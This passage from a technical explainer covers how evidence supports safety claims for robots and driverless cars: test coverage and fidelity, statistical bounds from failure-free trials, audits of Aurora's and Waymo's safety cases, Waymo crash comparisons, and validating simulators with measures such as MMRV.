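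Coverage is the share of the operating domain that the tests reach. If the engineer distinguishes five loads, four floor conditions, three light levels and six human postures, there are 360 combinations. There are too few real trials to test each combination even once. The simulated runs could test each one more than 270 times, but if every simulated person stands upright, those runs cover only 60 combinations, however often they are repeated. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated cases by the cause of the failure, so that many variants of one problem are not mistaken for broad coverage.

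Fidelity is how closely a test resembles real operation in the respects that affect the claim. Physical tests can lack it too. A dummy on a trolley does not move like a person, and a test floor may be cleaner than a working aisle. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to justify the test environment, whether it is simulated or physical. Connecting real components to a simulation, such as the robot's own camera, can improve it. Later sections cover how to measure a simulator's accuracy.

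A crude simulation can still produce useful evidence against a safety claim. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier research in which low-fidelity simulation uncovered bugs in a robot's navigation software. Engineers can investigate such a failure on the real machine, but a pass in the same simulation would justify little confidence in the robot's safety.

Hodge and colleagues' own tool searches for failures. One language model writes scenarios from the robot's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and another criticises them. After each simulation, the tool creates variants of the cases that came close to failure, or tries something new. A developer could add the resulting failures to a safety case, along with what the team did about them. But the developer could not use the share of scenarios that fail to estimate the failure rate in the aisle, because the tool looks for unusual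 scenarios.

The tested robot must also match the deployed one. A new policy may make the robot approach people faster, and a camera mounted 20 cm higher may miss someone on the floor. Some evidence still applies after a change, such as brake measurements after a software update that leaves the robot's maximum speed and load the same, but the developer has to show that the update did not delay the braking command.

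### When two tests share a wrong assumption

Suppose the robot has a serious fault in detecting people, and one in ten such faults affects only people who are kneeling. The simulator and the test aisle contain only upright figures, because the same engineer wrote both lists of scenarios, so both tests will always miss a kneeling-only fault. Each test misses any other detection fault 5% of the time, independently of the other test.

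The simulation alone misses the fault with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. The probability that both tests miss it is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 10.2%

The test aisle therefore adds fairly little. If the developer had treated the tests as independent, each with a 5% miss rate, the calculated risk would have been only 0.25%. More tests with upright figures would reduce the true risk towards 10% but never below it.

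If the test aisle includes kneeling figures and the test there misses either kind of fault 5% of the time, the probability that both tests miss the fault falls to 0.145 × 0.05, or about 0.7%. Using a test that drops the shared assumption reduces that probability far more than repeating the same test would.

Tests can also share an error through, for example, a faulty measuring instrument or an out-of-date map. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for dependence and common causes. A developer can ask someone else to choose the scenarios for the second test, and can check recordings from the aisle to see which postures occur. Combining dependent results in one estimate requires identifying the dependence and then using further statistics.

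### The audit of Aurora's safety case

Outside auditors may notice assumptions that a developer has stopped questioning. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case to examine the safety case for its driverless trucks. Edge Case said that over three months it had reviewed the structure of the entire case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared the case with UL 4600, other industry standards and safety elements from the American road safety regulator. It concluded that the case was well structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices and actively maintained.

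Those conclusions concern the quality of the safety case. Edge Case's announcement goes further and describes Aurora's claims as "backed by hard facts", but it does not give the number of claims in the sample or describe any weakness the auditors found. TruckNews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample representative, but the announcement does not.

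Auditing a random sample of claims is a good way to find widespread carelessness, but it can easily miss a single mistake. If 5% of claims had poor support, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only one claim in 500 were faulty, the chance would be about 10%. Yet a single mistake about detection could invalidate the main claim.

The auditor was also not fully independent. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board (Aurora, *Chris Urmson*). Edge Case disclosed this in its announcement and said that Urmson does not select projects or review or influence reports. That reduces the conflict, but Urmson still helps govern the firm that judged Aurora's work. Edge Case also measured Aurora partly against UL 4600, a standard it had helped to develop through Koopman. This gives the firm relevant expertise but makes it less likely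 to question the standard. These ties do not show that the audit's conclusions are wrong. The audit is useful evidence that Aurora has an organised safety case, but weaker evidence that its trucks are safe.

An outside audit of Waymo's safety case programme provided mostly evidence about the company's processes. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD examined its policies for managing and assessing safety cases, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme met an international assurance standard and an industry guide.

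### A proposed scale from T0 to T5

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) proposes six levels for describing how strong a claim of trustworthiness the evidence supports. It presents them as a framework for comparison and future standards, not as a certification scheme. The examples below apply the levels to the pallet robot.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Possible example |
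|---|---|---|
| T0 | No established claim | A filmed demonstration |
| T1 | Fixed behaviour within hard physical limits, under constant supervision | One slow route behind a barrier |
| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to take over | Lifting and carrying while a supervisor handles faults |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, with a timely response when those conditions no longer hold | Fetching pallets from aisle 12 and asking for help if the floor is wet |
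| T4 | Several tasks, including foreseeable failures, without immediate human help | A night shift in which the robot puts its load down safely if the planner fails |
| T5 | A claim that remains justified as tasks, software and conditions change | Repeated review of what the robot may do after updates |

A level applies to one robot doing one task in one place. The pallet robot might be at T3 in aisle 12 and at T0 in the loading yard. The assessment covers capability, safety, system assurance, evidence and governance during use. The weakest safety-critical dimension limits the level, so a very capable policy cannot make up for missing evidence about the brakes.

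This is more informative than calling a robot "trustworthy", but the proposal leaves numerical thresholds and acceptable risk to later standards for each field. Until those standards exist, two assessors could easily give the same robot different levels, and a manufacturer could advertise the higher one. T5 is also an odd choice for the top level, because it mainly concerns how well an organisation manages change. A simple robot whose software never changes might be extremely safe without needing such a process.

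### Objections to safety cases

Critics argue that a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and may explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. The best-known example of the problem is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

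Defenders reply that a good safety case includes a search for evidence against its own claims. A developer can pay a separate team to find failures and can decide in advance which results would defeat a claim. For instance, if the robot fails even once to detect a kneeling person within 3 m, the developer could suspend the detection claim until engineers understand the cause. These measures help only if the team is independent enough and the developer does not relax the rule just before a launch.

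Another objection is that safety cases rarely express confidence in numbers. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of each of the pallet robot's four claims. The probability that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how likely the claims are to be wrong together. Calling each claim "well supported" hides that range. But the 95% figures may be little more than guesses, so putting numbers on confidence does not solve the problem by itself.

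*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring system for safety cases. For each claim, assessors score whether the team has specified a process for supporting it and whether the team has followed that process. They assess the status of the evidence separately. The scores are mainly meant to guide internal improvements, since they can direct work to the weakest claims. They are not probabilities of safety. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are still underdeveloped. It proposes comparing a new argument with cases that experts have already reviewed. This can reveal a missing claim but may miss an error that all the cases share.

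A safety case can also become paperwork that satisfies an auditor and has no effect on the machine. Steve Kenner, chief safety officer of the truck developer Torc, answers that if producing safety evidence feels like extra work, the company needs to improve its development process. In this view, the evidence should come from tests and reviews that engineers need anyway. That is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company works this way. They could ask whether the safety case has ever led to a lower speed limit, an extra test or a delayed release, since one that hasn't is probably just paperwork.

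Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to "a given operating environment" when real environments change and nobody can define them completely. One response is to monitor the assumptions during operation. For aisle 12, the operator could count how often people kneel near the robot and how often it needs more than 0.45 m to brake. An increase in either would be a reason to review the safety case before anyone gets hurt.

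## What real-world trials can show

A real-world trial exposes a robot to conditions that nobody had to anticipate. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) followed three robots in Germany from controlled tests into public places. One collects cigarette ends and bottle caps in parks, one sweeps a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station, and the third is a humanoid that recommends books in a library.

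Some of the unexpected problems came from contact with real surfaces. The litter robot's vacuum could not lift bottle caps that had sunk into the grass. The sweeper removed all ten coffee spills in a cordoned-off test but spread the coffee around in a later public one. The litter robot also missed litter near visitors because it steered round them, and the library robot misunderstood its users because of background noise and an unstable network. Each robot completed only one or two scored runs per phase, so the results show that such problems occur but not how often.

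The pallet robot would need real-world tests because its brake pads wear down, low sun through a loading door can dazzle a camera, and a hot computer may take longer to send the braking command. A week of trials with a new robot could reveal that delay but very little of the brake wear, so the developer would have to repeat the braking tests as the robot ages.

### What a run without failures proves

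Suppose a robot fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, a tester can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 9.5% after 30 trials and 1% after 300. A robot that fails one trial in eleven would still have about a 6% chance of passing 30 in a row.

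The bound for the pallet robot, which made 200 real approaches without a collision, is 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that met 40 people a day would average more than one collision every two days. The robot may be much safer than that, but 200 trials are too few to show it.

If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in those trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count of trials starts again unless the earlier trials still apply to the new software.

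Independent trials are hard to arrange. Ten trials on the same afternoon, with the same floor, light and volunteers, partly repeat one another. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each session and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 300 trials in sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and the upper bound rises to 5.3%. Spreading the trials over more days, floors and people reduces the correlation.

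Showing that serious injuries are rare takes an impractical number of trial hours. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million operating hours, a developer would need three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would take over 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 would take about four months, but a fleet that size would already be in service, so the robots would have received permission to operate before the trial could justify it.

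### The mileage problem

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, set out this problem for self-driving cars. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a developer would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that a car was at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Detecting a small difference between two low death rates would take hundreds of billions of miles, because it requires data on many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

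Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. From RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. This assumes that crashes are about as likely to be fatal as they are with human drivers. A car that has few minor crashes but occasionally fails to brake at full speed could have a high death rate despite a low crash rate.

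"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven close to that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver. The company still considers this too few for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. The RAND estimate also assumes a constant level of risk, while Waymo's total combines many software releases that may differ in risk.

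### Comparing policies fairly

Ordinary task failures are far more common than injuries, so a few dozen well-designed trials can support a useful comparison. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is an example. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many different tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The researchers trained the model further on a single task and compared it with a policy trained on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 per combination in simulation.

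The researchers organised the real trials in bundles. Within each bundle, every policy faced the same starting arrangement of objects, and the policies ran in random order. To reproduce the arrangement, the operator moved the objects until they matched a picture of the required scene laid over the live camera image. The random order protects against changes in the surroundings. Without it, a policy that always went last might always have worse light. In simulation, the researchers also drew the starting arrangements at random, which prevents a developer from choosing easy ones.

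The operators did not know which policy they were testing, because an operator who expects the new model to win might give it a few extra seconds or count a doubtful grasp as a success. To leave less to judgement, the researchers also wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it.

Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, some of them from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original success result in 2.31% of cases and with the original answers to individual questions in 6.25%. Errors at these rates do little harm when policies succeed about half the time, the success rate the researchers aimed for, but they would make it impossible to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand.

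Testers also need a rule for when to stop. If they check the growing results five times with an ordinary test at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference that does not exist rises to about 14%. The Toyota researchers used a sequential test, which compares paired results as they come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough or the trials run out. This keeps the chance of finding a false difference at or below 5%.

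A sequential test can also help decide whether one robot is good enough. Suppose a failure rate of 5% is unacceptable and the developer hopes for 1%. The developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and accepts the robot if the score reaches 20. A robot that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. A run without failures reaches 20 after 73 trials, and one failure raises the number of successes needed to 112. A fixed test that allows no failures would need only 59 trials, but the robot would not pass if it failed once. The developer should decide beforehand when to stop testing if the score has not reached 20.

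In the Toyota trials, the model with further training had a significantly higher success rate on two of three familiar tasks under normal conditions. On five new and more complex tasks, its success rate was significantly higher on two, and it completed significantly more of the steps on four. Counting steps distinguishes a robot that almost finishes setting a breakfast table from one that never starts, though both fail the task.

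The researchers tested only one trained version of each policy, so their statistics do not show how much a second training run might have changed the result. They also found afterwards that they had made an error in preparing the model's training data. They did not set out to measure safety, and even if the robot had made no dangerous movement in one set of 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one in any given trial would be 5.8%.

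### Safety tests for public places

Memmesheimer and colleagues found few safety standards that apply to robots in public spaces. In the first of three phases, a panel that included roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists agreed on what to measure. In the second, the panel tested the robots in a laboratory, on a synthetic lawn and in a closed-off part of an underpass. In the third, testing moved to a working library in Duisburg, a public lawn in Munich and an open section of the underpass.

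Testers should define success in advance, as the panel did for the litter robot. In one run on the public lawn, the robot collected 16 of the 23 items the panel had put out. The robot's own log listed 219 items for the same run, including litter already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software misclassified as cigarette ends. Only the panel's count could give a success rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many items there were to collect.

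For the safety tests, the panel had objects made to represent a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera usually detected the objects but missed the grill leg, a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick. That is a serious failure in a park, because a robot could knock over a lit grill and scatter embers without touching anyone.

The camera was not part of a certified safety function, so protection depended on the bumper. The panel measured the force of impact by driving the robot at its normal speed of 0.3 m/s into instruments that imitate the stiffness of different parts of the body. The robot could go faster under remote control, and the force then exceeded the acceptable limit. A safety case based only on autonomous driving would not cover this, even though an operator may well take control just when something has gone wrong.

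The emergency stop buttons worked on the litter robot and the sweeper. The sweeper also stopped for test objects and at the edge of a staircase. Memmesheimer and colleagues report these results as passes but don't give the number of repetitions, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The library robot stayed attached to its charger, so the panel saw no need for complex safety tests.

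The panel ended the safety tests before the public phase, on the grounds that the robots had not changed. But the same paper describes the robots as continuously developed and reports that nobody systematically recorded their software versions. The surroundings did change, from a synthetic lawn to real grass with visitors on it. The tests did not cover electrical safety or long-term operation.

The panel also recorded a possible hazard under interaction quality rather than safety. During the controlled tests, the litter robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to move quickly out of its way. A developer who included only the safety results in a safety case could easily overlook this.

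### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis have driven far enough for useful comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Companies must report even minor crashes, whereas human drivers leave around half of theirs unreported. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore used the companies' descriptions to select the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 22% of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

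Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The table compares this study with Waymo's newest figures.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
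| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless exposure | About 50 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas and years | Human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most |
| Less severe crashes | 68% fewer that a person would report to the police | 82% fewer with any reported injury |
| More severe crashes | 81% fewer with an injury | 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |

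Chance is unlikely to explain the IIHS result. Although it is based on only 64 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. Errors in deciding which crashes to include could also affect the result, but the reduction would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of Waymo's driverless crashes.

Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The two analyses found 81% and 82% fewer injury crashes. This agreement supports the methods more than the underlying data, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

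Results for San Francisco vary widely with the method used. IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, since crash risk varies by area. This adjustment is reasonable, but any error in it affects the result.

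The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says that being safer than humans is better than nothing but still an "unlivable standard". Waymo says that the comparison measures how its cars affect current road safety, and that its safety case has to establish whether they are safe enough. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

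A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, a more demanding benchmark. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so better vehicles seem to explain little of the difference.

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it is not evidence about motorways or icy roads. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Any claim based on the figures should include these limits in its operating domain.

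### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's crash comparison excludes crashes in which its car made no contact, even if the car may have contributed. This matches the human data, because police records do not count such vehicles either. But neither side of the comparison would count a car that swerves and causes two others to collide. The comparison also omits near misses, and it includes a robotaxi that stops in the road and blocks an ambulance only if another vehicle hits it.

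A combined rate can also hide a fault in new software. The human benchmark for serious injury or death is 0.21 crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule a new release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show it is at least as safe as human drivers. Before then, a fault in the release would barely affect an average based on 271 million miles. This is one reason a regulator may need to order a recall while a company's overall crash rate still looks excellent.

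The pallet robot's operator would also need a suitable measure of exposure. In an aisle that is often empty, counting encounters with people is more informative than counting hours of operation, provided the operator records the speed and distance in each encounter.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Real tests of dangerous behaviour can hurt someone, and so can collecting training data for it. Sinha and colleagues argue that teaching a robot to behave safely in dangerous situations may require putting people and robots in harm's way, and that researchers have largely left the safety implications unexplored.

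Replacing people with dummies removes most of the danger. Memmesheimer and colleagues wanted test objects that represented the place of use, followed a standard design and were quick to set up. Such objects are suitable for testing detection and force, but they cannot show how people react.

Developers can also increase exposure in stages. The pallet robot might first approach dummies slowly, then at full speed, then pass trained volunteers and finally work among staff. Before each stage, the developer would set how many near misses would stop the trial. Success in an early stage justifies only a small step, because a robot has sixteen times as much kinetic energy at 1.2 m/s as at 0.3 m/s. Precautions can change what the test measures. In the Ulm underpass, many pedestrians kept away from the sweeper, partly because of the markings around its work area.

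Pedestrians in a public trial may not know that it is happening, so they may not have the chance to refuse that volunteers have. Developers should therefore test the most dangerous approaches only with dummies and in simulation.

A safety driver, who can take over a test vehicle at any moment, protects the public while the developer collects data. But the crash rate then measures the vehicle and the driver together. If the driver prevents a share d of the crashes that the vehicle would otherwise have, and n encounters pass without a crash, the upper bound for the vehicle alone is roughly:

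3 / (n(1 − d))

With 300 encounters and a driver who prevents 95% of crashes, the bound is 20% instead of 1%.

Nobody knows d exactly, so developers also examine the takeovers. Suppose a vehicle has two crashes and 100 takeovers in a million miles. Without the driver, it might have had between two and 102 crashes, assuming each takeover prevented at most one. Replaying the takeovers in simulation can narrow this range, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic reacts. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so a fall in takeovers does not prove that the software has improved.

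The driver may become a weaker safeguard as the vehicle gets better. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars makes drivers' attention lapse, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Trained safety drivers may do better, but they face the same monotony. The IIHS researchers avoided this problem by excluding supervised driving from Waymo's crash rate, which left out 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes.

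## What simulated tests can show

How much a simulated test reveals depends on how the simulator computes the robot's surroundings. It also depends on whether the developer wants to find failures, compare policies or estimate how often the robot will fail.

### Four kinds of simulator

A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide from their shapes, masses and friction. Engineers have to supply these values, and some keep the simulation matched to one machine, as JPL does with the Perseverance rover. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of 247 papers on robot testing, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) name friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise as causes of differences between simulated and real behaviour. For example, a sack that sags when lifted is much harder to simulate than a rigid box.

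Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, divide the simulation-to-reality gap for robot arms into a control gap and a visual gap. A control gap means the same commands move the simulated arm differently from the real one. To reduce it, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed nearly the same path as in reality. A visual gap means the simulated camera images look different from real ones. They reduced it by placing photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copying textures from real images onto those objects.

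Software can also rebuild a whole scene from photographs. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new angles. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to copy real scenes into simulation. The result can look very realistic, but photographs don't show how heavy or slippery a box is, and the software has to guess at surfaces that weren't photographed.

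Vehicle developers often test new software by replaying the sensor readings from an earlier drive and examining what the software would have done. The readings are real, including effects such as rain on the lens, but the recorded people cannot react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, a recorded pedestrian still walks as if it had not. The recorded images also soon stop matching the vehicle's position, because they were taken from a place it would not have reached. Engineers can replace the recorded pedestrian with a simulated one, but then the result depends on a model of human behaviour.

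A world model is a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action, often as video. The policy receives the predicted images, chooses its next action and receives new predictions. Developers don't have to build virtual objects or specify their friction, but the predictions can break the laws of physics. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists errors in which objects pass through one another, jump to a new place, disappear or make physically impossible contact.

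### Three uses that need different accuracy

Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of simulated runs but only 60% of real ones, and policy B succeeds in 70% of simulated runs but only 40% of real ones. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and even gets the 20-point difference right, so a developer choosing between them would pick the better one. But a safety case that relied on the simulation would put A's failure rate at 10%, when the real rate is 40%.

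A simulator can rank policies correctly despite its errors, as long as the errors affect all the policies in much the same way. This condition can easily fail if one policy was trained in the simulator and the others were not.

A search for failures can tolerate larger simulator errors, because engineers can check each result. If a simulator produces 50 ways to hit a worker and 40 of them could not happen, the developer still learns of ten real problems. Sorting them out takes time but is usually worthwhile. A search that finds no failures is much less useful.

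Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use of simulation, especially if failures are rare. Suppose low sun blinds the pallet robot's camera in one approach in 1,000, a tenth of these cases end in a collision, and the simulator does not include glare. The omission would hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed 60% to 90% of the time. But the real collision rate would be at least one in 10,000 approaches. A developer who relied on the simulation to claim a rate of one in a million would be wrong by a factor of at least 100, however many runs they had simulated.

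### How to search for failures

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random from a distribution that describes what happens in the aisle. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate in the simulator. When failures are rare, this method needs many runs. If one approach in 25,000 ends in a collision, there is about a two-in-three chance that 10,000 random runs will produce none. Hodge and colleagues add that an obstacle may be hazardous only if other obstacles stand in particular places, and random sampling seldom produces such combinations.

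Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for this in the calculation. The estimated failure rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here x_i is the scenario in run i, and F is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. p is the scenario's probability in real operation, and q is its probability in the test. A scenario that the test makes 500 times as common therefore counts for 1/500 as much.

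Suppose a worker steps out at close range in one approach in 1,000, and the developer raises this to one in two in simulation. Each close-range run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 10,000 runs produce 200 collisions, all at close range, the estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 25,000 approaches. Random sampling would need about five million runs to produce as many collisions.

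A single unexpected collision in an ordinary approach would raise the estimate sixfold. The test made ordinary approaches rarer, so this collision would have a weight of about 2, as much as 1,000 close-range collisions combined. The estimate also depends on p, which someone has to measure in the real aisle. If workers step out at close range in one approach in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate, even if the simulator is perfect.

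Adaptive stress testing searches for whole sequences of events that lead to failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances at each moment, such as when the worker starts to walk and how noisy the sensor is. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it learns to find the most likely failures. This gives engineers a list of plausible accidents to prevent, but does not measure how often accidents happen. Hodge and colleagues object that reinforcement learning can take millions of rounds of training and needs a carefully designed reward.

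### Sampling near the boundary: ROBOGATE

A simulated run teaches the developer little if the robot almost always succeeds or almost always fails under the conditions tested. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) therefore concentrated its runs in the conditions where success turns into failure. Kim used a physics engine, with a scripted program rather than a learned policy controlling the robot as it picked up objects and put them down.

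The first stage had 10,000 runs with a Franka Panda arm. Conditions such as friction and the object's mass and size varied by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads values evenly over each range. Kim's software divided each range into ten bins and marked those with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The second stage had another 10,000 runs inside the marked bins. On one graphics card, these runs and 10,000 more with a second arm took less than 14 hours.

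From the Franka runs, Kim calculated the friction μ at which half of all attempts succeed with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 0.1 kg object, the formula gives 0.43, which matches Kim's figure. For a 1 kg object, it gives 0.82, but Kim reports 0.62. According to the fitted model, only about 38% of attempts would succeed at 0.62, so the reported figure is unsuitable as a limit. Kim also suggests a minimum friction of 0.49 as an operating constraint, but this is the average point at which half of all attempts fail, and Kim's test for deployment requires a success rate of at least 92%.

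The second stage may have helped less than Kim claims. With data from that stage, the AUC of a model that predicts failures rose from 0.754 to 0.780. AUC is the probability that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Kim says both scores come from equal numbers of runs, but elsewhere gives 0.754 as the result for the first stage alone, so the gain could come from having twice as much data.

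Kim ran 10,000 trials with each of three other arms, all using suction. The UR5e succeeded in 74.3% of trials, the UR10e in 61.6% and the UR3e in 9.6%. The UR3e can reach only 0.5 m, and the centre of the work area was about that far away. Suction also eliminated drops in transit, which made up over a quarter of the Franka arm's failures, so a map of where one gripper fails is a poor guide to where another will fail.

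Kim then tested seven versions of vision-language-action models on 68 industrial scenarios. All seven failed every time, while the scripted program always succeeded. One of the seven, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had a success rate of 97.65% on LIBERO, a benchmark that uses a different physics engine, after training on its data. Kim attributes the difference to the change of simulator and writes at one point that the surroundings, camera, instructions and starting conditions were the same, but elsewhere lists differences in the objects, lighting, camera and layout. A fault in the software that connected the models to the simulator could also explain the zero scores. The scripted program's success does not rule this out, since that program presumably did not depend on camera images.

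GR00T missed every object it was supposed to pick up, but still scored 49 out of 100 on Kim's overall measure, partly because it never collided with anything.

Kim did not check any of these results on hardware, though 500 real trials with a Franka arm are planned. Kim acknowledges that until those trials are done, the calculated boundary applies only to the simulator.

### Checking a simulator against real trials

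Researchers validate a simulator by running paired trials, which test the same policy in matching real and simulated conditions. Li and colleagues did this in about 1,500 trials for SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robot arms, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates. They wanted to give developers a quick way to compare policies, and they emphasise that simulation cannot completely replace real trials.

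A common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. The policies that scored 90% and 70% in simulation but 60% and 40% in reality would have an r of 1, as would any two policies that the simulator ranked correctly. With more policies, r is below 1 if the relationship is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. Chance alone can also change r a lot when the policies are about equally good.

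Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. For N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

The measure is the average of each policy's worst violation, so a result of 0 means the whole ranking is correct. The table compares two invented simulators.

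| | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy 3 | 35% | 70% | 66% |
| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Average error | | 30 points | 20 points |

Simulator A reverses the order of two policies that are almost equally good in reality, which does little harm, whereas simulator B ranks the best policy last. A developer who wants to rank policies should therefore prefer A, even though B's success rates are closer to the real ones on average. Neither simulator is accurate enough to estimate a failure rate unless real trials can correct its errors.

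### Gemini Robotics policies in a video model

Google DeepMind trained its Veo 2 video model further on robot data to predict what four cameras will show as a two-armed robot moves. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), eight versions of a policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the video model and in reality. People judged whether each eight-second simulated run succeeded. The simulated runs ranked the versions accurately, but their success rates were lower than the real ones.

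The researchers also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then arranged real scenes to match. They ran over 1,600 real trials across the altered and unaltered scenes. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. If each of the four kinds of change contributed one point, the correlation is weak evidence on its own, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time.

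The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When the researchers told it to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. A developer could respond by collecting more training data with unfamiliar objects.

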